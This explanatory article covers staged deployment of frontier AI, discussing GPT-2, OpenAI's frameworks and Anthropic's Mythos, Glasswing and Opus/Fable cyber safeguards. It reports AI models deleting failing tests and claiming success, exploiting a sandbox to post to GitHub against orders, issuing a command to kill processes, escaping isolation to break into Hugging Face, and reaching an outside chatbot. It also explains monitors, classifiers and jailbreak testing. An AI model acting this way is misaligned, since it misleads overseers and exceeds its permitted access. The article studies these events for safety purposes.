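# Staged deployment of frontier AI models: what earlier releases taught later ones

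## What staged deployment means and how it is meant to teach

Staged deployment is the practice of giving people access to an AI model in steps and using what happens at each step to decide on the next. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, have released some of their systems this way since 2019. They do so partly out of caution, because a fault does less damage if it reaches a hundred users than if it reaches a hundred million. Several developers also make the bolder claim that watching today's model in use teaches them how to make its more powerful successors safe. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it expects AI to progress through a series of increasingly useful systems with no sudden leap, and that experience with the current system is therefore the way to prepare for the next. This reasoning depends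 on whether lessons from one model hold for its successor.

### The terms, and an example

Staged deployment covers two practices, staged release and iterative deployment. In a staged release, a developer widens access to one model in steps, with a review between steps. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks, and that findings from the smaller sizes would guide decisions about the larger ones. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses experience with each to prepare the next.

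The line between them is blurry and disputed. In its statement, OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2 to an older view that artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks) would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected that account. He called the release entirely consistent with iterative deployment because OpenAI had proceeded in increments and shared lessons at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Brundage seems to be right, because the plan that he and his colleagues described in 2019 is iterative deployment on a smaller scale, with successive sizes of one model instead of successive generations of models.

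Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. It is often riskier than it sounds. At OpenAI, a model in internal deployment can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Trusted access gives a model's riskier capabilities to vetted users only. OpenAI runs two such programmes, Daybreak for people who defend computer networks and Rosalind for life scientists.

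Suppose a company trains a model called Heron 1 and lets two hundred of its engineers use it for their daily work, which is called internal deployment. After a month, the company finds in its logs that when a software test fails, Heron 1 sometimes deletes the test and reports success. It retrains the model, checks that the fix worked, and then gives what is called trusted access to the security teams of thirty hospitals, who may use Heron 1 to look for flaws in their own networks. Two months later, it releases Heron 1 to the public with the flaw-finding ability blocked. Widening access in steps like this is called a staged release. A year later, the company trains Heron 2 and checks whether it also deletes failed tests before letting any engineer use it. Using what it learned from one model to test the next is called iterative deployment, but the company still has to hope that the old check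 can catch whatever failures Heron 2 has.

### How developers test and guard a model

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. OpenAI told the UK AI Safety Summit that, before GPT-4's public release, outside red-teamers tested whether it could help with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, increase cyber risk, pose dangers when allowed to use tools, or copy itself. OpenAI now also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environments, or sandboxes, in which it trains new models.

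Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, among other things. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, such as a forbidden request presented as a scene in a novel. Developers train models to refuse such requests and also add classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block harmful requests, outputs or actions. A jailbreak that works on the main model then has to get past the classifier as well. Some classifiers inspect the main model's internal activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system at OpenAI that does this at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of the use it monitors.

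When developers launch a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI has promised to publish its findings on dangerous capabilities with each frontier release. A system card is the developer's own account, and outsiders generally lack the material to check it.

### The learning loop

In staged deployment, a developer releases a model for limited use, observes how it behaves, diagnoses any problems, and builds a new evaluation or safeguard before widening access. It then reuses that evaluation or safeguard on the next model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one pass through most of this process in unusual detail.

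The model could work alone for very long stretches, and OpenAI began with limited, monitored use inside the company. To limit use, a developer must know who has the model, what it can access and how to withdraw it. A developer that hosts the model controls all of this itself.

Observation depends on records of what the user asked, what the model did and, where the model writes out its reasoning, what that reasoning was. In this case the records showed failures that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations, the tests it runs before releasing a model, had missed. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one trial it worked on a public benchmark whose entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public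 site for sharing code. After an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and posted to GitHub. OpenAI later paused access because of incidents like this one. The developer holds nearly all such records, while users see their own sessions and outsiders see only what becomes public.

Diagnosis means working out why the failure happened, and it requires the most closely guarded information: training data, saved versions of the model, and the means to run the episode again. OpenAI found that its controls judged one action at a time, so a series of steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something no one would have approved. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Outsiders have rarely been able to check such findings. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire,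 METR and Transluce would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation.

OpenAI responded by turning the incidents into new tests, training the model to retain instructions for longer, and building a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is limited because OpenAI published no figures, graded the misses itself, and acknowledged that a replay will not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had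 permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it ran.

Whoever decides on wider access needs the test results and a judgement about the remaining risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. So the company that stands to gain from a release also holds the evidence and makes the decision. The framework also sets capability thresholds, above which dangerous abilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it must have safeguards in place during development too. With the long-running model, OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards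 over the next several weeks.

The last step is to apply what was learned to the next model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* formally includes insights from other deployed models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the inputs to a risk assessment. In practice, before staff may use a new model outside its sandbox, OpenAI also replays logged sessions from Codex, its coding assistant, to measure how the model tends to behave, 日本時事新聞 reports. But the July account follows a single model before and after repair, and offers no evidence about a successor. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's releases would always fit that description.

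### What a release can teach

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's three aims for iterative deployment: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. Providing those benefits is a reason to release a model, but developers don't learn from it how to make the next model safe. The first aim groups safety with misuse, though developers learn about the two in quite different ways.

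A developer can learn a good deal about how a model behaves without releasing it. OpenAI found the long-running model's failures internally. They were examples of what researchers call misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended, without anyone trying to cause harm. Public release adds variety, because outsiders bring tasks and computer systems that no company's staff would think of.

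Misuse is hard to anticipate because engineers can play the part of a fraudster but lack a fraudster's motives and patience. After opening GPT-3 to outside developers, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Evidence of misuse is also scattered. The developer of a hosted model sees the requests and can search for patterns across accounts, while the damage is visible to the victim, or to a bank or social media platform. Developers cannot track some users at all, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that governments and specialist firms were better placed than OpenAI to track state-sponsored groups.

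Schools, courts, regulators and other laboratories also learn how to respond to a technology once it exists. OpenAI hoped that GPT-2's slow release would give researchers time to reduce the risks and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it read. It also signed research partnerships with four outside institutions and published a generic version of the contract. These lessons may outlast the model that prompted them. Developers can reuse the contract template for later models, whereas a finding about GPT-2's biases may not apply to them. However, the knowledge is spread across many separate bodies, and a developer cannot tell from its logs whether a school or a regulator has adapted.

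### What a developer can take back

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and every request passes through them. The developer can close an account, tighten a classifier, bring back an older version or switch the model off. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has built a central control for its research workloads that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop.

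Open weights allow none of this. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them and has enough computing power can run the model. The developer can delete the file from its own site, but not the copies other people have downloaded. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels from fully closed to fully open, and notes that downloadable models are hard to track for misuse and make it easier for users to disable safety controls. But they also let outside researchers study a model far more thoroughly. Restricting downloads to approved people is unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

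A staged release cannot always be reversed. Each size of GPT-2 could be downloaded once OpenAI released it, so the company could not take it back and controlled only the release of larger sizes. That control was also weakening, since students had replicated the model by the time OpenAI released the largest version. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that withholding this version would not stop a motivated group from building its own.

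Hosting also has limits, because it gives the developer control over the model but not over output that others already have. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission that its long-running model had made against orders, but other entrants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cite its method.

### Timeline

- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million parameters.
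- **May 2019:** OpenAI releases the 355-million-parameter GPT-2.
- **August 2019:** OpenAI releases the 774-million-parameter GPT-2.
- **November 2019:** OpenAI releases the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI begins to give outside developers and researchers hosted access to its models through an interface for building applications.
- **2022:** Stable Diffusion's weights leak during its staged release.
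- **November 2022:** OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public as a hosted service.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 after outside red-teaming.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI (2025) recalled in its update for the Paris AI summit.
- **March 2025:** Brundage publicly disputes OpenAI's new account of the GPT-2 release.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI publishes a revised Preparedness Framework.
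- **July 2026:** OpenAI models escape isolation during an internal cyber evaluation and break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **20 July 2026:** OpenAI reports that it paused, repaired and restored its long-running model.
- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI announces that it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
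- **1 September 2026:** OpenAI places its Astra model at the Critical level for cyber capability, its first model there, in *Path to Astra*.
- **20 September to 1 October 2026:** OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training reaches an outside chatbot.
- **16 November 2026:** OpenAI names its four embedded assessors.
- **18 November 2026:** OpenAI describes its research, internal and external stages, with a safety review between them, in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

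## The case for releasing each generation before the next

OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that developers should deploy weaker versions of AI so that they rarely face "one shot to get it right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended this view ever since, including after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He and OpenAI have given four main arguments for it: laboratories cannot foresee every use of a model, mistakes do less harm while models are weak, society needs time and experience to adapt, and small steps are safer than a sudden jump.

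### Laboratories cannot foresee every use

OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It could not predict all the ways people would benefit from a model or abuse it, so it planned to release each system to a gradually growing group and build safeguards against the misuse that actually occurred.

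Releasing each generation before the next makes later models safer only if real use exposes problems that testers miss, the developer notices them, and the lessons apply to the next model. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is some evidence that testers miss problems. After two years of hosting its models for outside developers, OpenAI reported that it had found limitations in existing evaluations and was building new benchmarks and classifiers to address them.

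Feedback on one release has also been used to improve the next model. OpenAI used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as incorrect as a main source of data for improving GPT-4's accuracy, and by its own measure GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. Some of that gain may have come from GPT-4 being a more capable model. Users can also report wrong answers easily because they often recognise them, but they are much less likely to notice that a model has cheated on a task and hidden it well.

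The argument shows that laboratory tests are not enough, but not that a developer has to release a model to everyone. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model by letting its own staff use it. At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Altman seemed to go further. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he said facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, and described the recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents as learning experiences. IT之家's *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展* gives a weaker version, in which he called real-world testing one important way to understand the risks.

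The weaker version is easier to defend. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so any lessons from that incident did not come from a public release. Altman had also already written in *Our principles* (April 2026) that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company also needed progress on technical alignment, the work of getting models to do what people intend.

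### Mistakes cost less while models are weaker

A developer that finds and corrects a fault in a weaker model may never have to deal with it in a stronger one. Suppose a model tends to ignore instructions that get in the way of finishing a task. If it can only write text, the result is a bad answer, but if it runs a company's servers, the result might be a deleted database. This is why OpenAI wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

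The argument assumes that the weak model has the same fault as the strong one, and that the correction lasts. It also assumes that weak models do little damage, but even a minor fault can hurt a lot of people if a product is popular enough. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers had fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". His complaint is partly about fairness, since the company learns from the release while other people bear much of the harm.

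This argument gets weaker as models get stronger, because each mistake can do more harm. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, when it wrote that the harms of deployment might come to outweigh the benefits, in which case it would significantly change its plans. In 2025, it wrote that instead of releasing a model broadly, it could test the model in a secure setting, give access only to trusted users, or release tools that an AI had developed but not the AI itself. OpenAI did not say in either text how much risk would trigger the change, though its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for particular dangers.

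By late 2026, Altman was speaking of higher stakes. He said that the Hugging Face incident had put OpenAI "in a different league" and led to its biggest change in safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that he thought it would be "very bad" if the world and AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the same event that the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August.

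### Society needs time and direct experience

OpenAI argued in 2023 that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, experience its benefits and harms, adapt the economy and pass regulation. It added that planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult because most expert predictions had been wrong so far. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a commentary published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point, that people can prepare better for superintelligence, both technically and politically, when they have "concrete AIs to think about".

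In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies developed seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. The comparison is good because nobody could have written sensible traffic laws before there was traffic. But many of those protections took decades, and people died in the meantime. A society that gets a new generation of AI every year or so may still be working out rules for one when the next arrives.

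Altman's own experience suggests that adaptation is slow. He had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4, but in an August 2026 interview he admitted that he had been wrong, because "the economy just has so much inertia". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he was grateful for this, since it would make the transition "smoother and slower". He may be right about jobs and businesses, but inertia also slows the learning that early release is supposed to bring about. A firm that still works as it did before GPT-4 hasn't learned much about living with it. Inertia also gives little protection against fraudsters and hackers, who can adopt a new model without going through a procurement process.

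### Small steps and the overhang argument

In its 2023 essay, OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. A takeoff is the period in which the first systems to match human abilities give way to much more powerful ones. One argument for frequent releases is that they keep the steps small by preventing an overhang, a stock of unused capacity, such as computing power, that builds up while visible progress stands still and then allows a sudden jump.

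Suppose the computing power used to train the largest models grows fivefold every year. A developer that releases a model now, another in a year and another in two years will train them with 1, 5 and 25 units of computing power. Each release is a fivefold step, but if the developer skips the middle one, the public goes straight from 1 to 25. More generally, if computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, a gap of *t* years between releases allows a jump of *g* to the power *t*. At fivefold growth, that is about 2.2 times after six months and 125 times after three years.

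A model trained with 25 times the computing power will not necessarily be 25 times as capable. The calculation also leaves out better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. If better methods also doubled each year what a unit of computing power could achieve, effective computing power would grow tenfold a year, and a two-year gap would allow a 100-fold jump.

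The obvious problem with this argument is that withholding a release does not stop training. Altman wrote in September 2026 that Astra had "been done training for a while now", as The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman* reports, although OpenAI had not yet released it. When a developer keeps training in private, its own staff still see every intermediate model, and only the public faces the jump. At fivefold growth, the possibilities over two years look like this:

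| What the developer does | Largest step for its staff | Largest step for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and releases a model every year | 5 times | 5 times |
| Trains every year but skips the middle release | 5 times | 25 times |
| Stops training while computing power builds up, then uses it all at once | 25 times | 25 times |
| Stops training, then trains and releases an intermediate model first | 5 times | 5 times |

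So a developer can take small steps without public releases. The overhang argument is stronger when applied to society's need to adapt, because private training widens the gap between the models that exist and those the public has experienced.

A pause in training does not have to end in a jump either. Before training the 25-unit model, the developer could train a 5-unit model with a fifth of the computing power and study that first. It might be reluctant to if competitors were close behind, but the overhang itself would not prevent it.

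Another objection is that the growth rate depends partly on releases. Successful products bring in revenue and investment, which the company can spend on more computing power. IT之家 reports that OpenAI raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to TheWrap, Brockman said at DealBook that access to computing power would increasingly determine which companies gained an advantage.

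Suppose computing power grows fivefold a year with annual releases but would grow only threefold a year without them. Annual releases would still give the public smaller steps, of 5 times each instead of a single jump of 9 times after two years. But by the end of those two years, people would have to deal with a model using 25 times the original computing power instead of 9 times. The releases would make them safer only if experience with the intermediate model protected them more than slower growth would have.

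The size of this effect is hard to know. Altman wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI was buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", so its spending seems to depend heavily on what investors expect it to earn later. Investors might also fund the company after seeing an impressive model it had not released. But in 2023 OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment, and an argument for release that assumes a fixed growth rate omits that harm.

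### Why the view depends on continuous progress

In 2025, OpenAI explained its strategy by contrasting two ways AI might develop. In a "discontinuous" world, AI systems suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world. All developers can do is practise for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power justifies. In the "continuous" world that OpenAI now expects, developers can learn from each system as it comes. OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because people who expected a sudden leap saw it as bad for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

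All four arguments assume that AI progress is continuous. If the next model is radically different from the current one, users of the current one may never run into the problems that matter, and people may learn nothing about serious mistakes from minor ones. Schools and regulators may adapt to the wrong technology. Frequent releases will not keep the steps between models small if a single new training method can greatly increase capabilities.

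But new abilities can appear suddenly even when a model's predictions improve continuously. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on text that it keeps out of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as this figure fell. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in writing before it answered. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities emerge in cybersecurity and mathematics.

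Pachocki stressed that it would have been hard to predict that these abilities would appear at these levels. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before it upgraded to a model at about 0.76 and answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

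This counts against the claim that using the current model prepares a developer for the next one. OpenAI could not have learned from chatting with GPT-3.5 when a model would become a skilled hacker. But unpredictable abilities are a good reason to take small steps. A developer that goes from 0.80 to 0.76 and stops to examine the model will probably have fewer surprises to handle at once than one that goes straight to 0.70. It can examine the model before any public release, though, so Pachocki's evidence supports caution in training at least as much as it supports early deployment.

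Even the size of a step is hard to judge from perplexity. Pachocki acknowledged that reasoning in writing makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. He also expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest perplexity they can reach, according to Mint's *Explained*. A developer could therefore see perplexity improve more slowly while its models gained capability faster than before.

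OpenAI has never claimed that continuity is guaranteed. In 2025, it wrote that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. In 2023, it expected that even a transition that started slowly would "happen pretty quickly in the final stages", because an AGI might speed up its own development. In 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that within the next few years, AI systems doing AI research would determine the pace of progress.

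If that happens, the gaps between models could widen just as the models become most dangerous, and the lessons from each would be less useful when developers needed them most. OpenAI would then need a way to notice in time that its old lessons no longer applied. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He expects AI to help with that monitoring work, but The Free Press Journal reports that he doubts the work will progress fast enough to keep up if training accelerates as much as it could.

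### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage praised most of OpenAI's 2025 statement but objected to its use of GPT-2 as an example of caution suited to a discontinuous world, where AGI arrives suddenly. He said "none of it" had rested on that expectation. Nolan reports that Brundage remembered many security experts thanking OpenAI for its care.

Brundage was more worried about the future than the history. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would make people who raised concerns look alarmist and require them to produce "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Without it, the company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

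The burden of proof matters because there is usually little evidence about a new model before people use it. If nobody knows whether a model can help an amateur make a weapon, for example, the developer releases it when the people urging caution have to prove that it can, and withholds it when the developer has to prove that it can't.

OpenAI did not adopt the rule that Brundage feared, since it wrote elsewhere in the same statement that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize". But Brundage had good reason to object to how the statement used GPT-2. GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, but that does not show that the caution was excessive, because OpenAI had to decide in 2019 without knowing how things would turn out. OpenAI also has a commercial incentive to remember early caution as a mistake because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*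 observed, learning from products already on sale fits its business strategy.

OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. The closest thing to a reply came from Altman in April 2026, though he did not mention Brundage. He wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was obviously "misplaced" in retrospect, but that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, one of the most important things it had figured out. Altman thus partly conceded Brundage's point, since he treated the GPT-2 release as the origin of the current strategy rather than part of an older one. He still judged the worry by how things turned out. But in the same essay he promised to err on the side of caution when uncertain and to relax constraints as evidence came in, which is roughly the order Brundage wanted.

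In November 2026, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards in place before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The proposal leaves open who would carry the burden of proof for models that stay below those thresholds.

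## The case for releasing in tiers behind tested safeguards

A developer can also limit a model's most dangerous abilities to vetted users until it has tested the necessary safeguards on a weaker model. Anthropic adopted this plan in April 2026, when it decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic said it would first test new cyber safeguards on less capable models, and use what it learned to work towards a broad release of models as capable as Mythos.

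This plan depends less than OpenAI's on the weaker model resembling the stronger one. A developer can use a weaker model to learn how its next model will misbehave only if the two share faults. But a classifier runs separately from the main model, and a request for ransomware looks much the same whichever model receives it, so a classifier that works on one model has a fair chance of working on the next. It could still fail, because a stronger model attracts more determined attackers and may help them in ways that nobody trained the classifier to spot.

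The weaker model also helps a developer decide how strict to make its classifier. Suppose users send a million requests about cybersecurity, of which 1,000 are harmful. A lenient classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would miss 50 harmful requests and block about 10,000 harmless ones. A strict classifier that catches 99.5% and wrongly blocks 10% would miss only 5 but block about 100,000 harmless ones. The lenient setting may be fine for a model that is bad at hacking but reckless for one that is good at it. Developers need real traffic to measure how many requests each setting misses or wrongly blocks, and they can collect it from a weaker model at lower risk.

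### Capability thresholds as gates

Developers use capability thresholds to decide which models need a tiered release behind tested safeguards. OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels separately for three areas. It reserves them for abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
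|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
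| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment even before large-scale internal use, because a model that can get past sandboxes and monitoring could leave the company unable to track any other risk. Once a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

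In a footnote, OpenAI gives one reason for such gates. It says past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but new kinds of severe harm may require significant safeguards before they first occur. For example, a company can't learn from earlier releases how to prevent the first AI-assisted pandemic.

Anthropic, by contrast, publishes regular Risk Reports about its models under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model changes the analysis. The policy still has thresholds, such as whether a model can speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview assesses four risks under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research. Cyberattacks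 are not among them. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks to be low and said it did not withhold the model because of the policy's requirements.

The most prominent withheld model of early 2026 did not cross a formal threshold. Anthropic withheld it on its own judgement, which let the company respond to a danger that its thresholds did not cover. But its policy would apparently have allowed a general release, and a company under more commercial pressure might have gone ahead with one.

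### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic had warned, in a blog post leaked before the launch, that coming models would exploit vulnerabilities in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

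Anthropic responded by giving defenders a head start. Through *Project Glasswing*, it gave the model to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose maintainers often have little money for security.

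On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The Financial Times reported that the new partners included Samsung and NATO (cited in 9to5Mac, 2026).

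Anthropic expected the head start to be short because many other companies would have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months. Some of them might release those models without safeguards. Anthropic's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but a flaw remains a risk until someone fixes it.

Anthropic could not learn from Glasswing whether its safeguards would stop an attacker. The partners were professional defenders who had agreed to terms of use, and Anthropic wanted them to use the abilities it meant to block for everyone else. To test the safeguards, it needed a model the public could use.

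### What the Opus releases tested

About a week after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a less powerful model, and said it was the first on which it would test the new safeguards. These automatically detected and blocked requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk hacking. Security professionals could apply to a Cyber Verification Program to use the model for legitimate work. During training, Anthropic had also tried to make Opus 4.7 worse at hacking without weakening its other abilities.

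Opus 4.8 followed in late May. In tests without safeguards, Anthropic found it somewhat better than Opus 4.7 at most cyber tasks but less capable overall than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not designated Opus 4.8 as a separate test, but the release extended the trial to a slightly stronger model. At launch, Anthropic said it still needed stronger cyber safeguards before a general release of Mythos-class models.

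A useful trial would have measured how much misuse the safeguards stopped, how many harmless requests they blocked and how often people got round them. In its announcements of Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, the public Mythos-class model that came next, Anthropic gave no figures for any of these from the public use of Opus 4.7. The evidence it did publish came mostly from tests of Fable 5:

- **Blocked misuse:** In one outside partner's test, Fable 5 refused every harmful single-message request to plan a cyberattack, develop an exploit or evade defences. It refused even when the testers used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The partner found its safeguards more robust than those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.
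- **False alarms:** The classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This figure covers biology and other topics as well as hacking, and includes requests that Anthropic meant to block. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for Opus.
- **Jailbreaks:** Anthropic had an automated attacker spend up to 400 turns trying to get each model to complete a short hacking task, starting again or going back whenever the model blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the Opus models. Most of the tasks were simple, however, and some were as easy as encrypting files on a remote server.

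These tests suggest that the safeguards improved from Opus to Fable, but they don't show that Anthropic improved them in response to public use. Anthropic described Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones with extra coverage, but did not say which changes, if any, came from watching Opus users. It had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch, and they might have made most of the same improvements without learning from public use.

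Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, low-risk uses such as finding flaws that other models can also find, and benign uses such as debugging. On its Opus and Sonnet models, it blocked the prohibited and high-risk categories. On Fable 5, it also blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests to leave what it calls a safety margin. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches something fairly harmless before anything dangerous.

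Opus 4.7 was an imperfect stand-in for a Mythos-level model. Anthropic expects criminals to try hard to get at Mythos-level skills because those skills are valuable, but criminals had much less reason to attack Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had tried to make worse at hacking. Anthropic could learn from the Opus trial about false alarms and familiar tricks, but not about how hard people would try to get at a more capable model.

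### Fable 5's release, suspension and return

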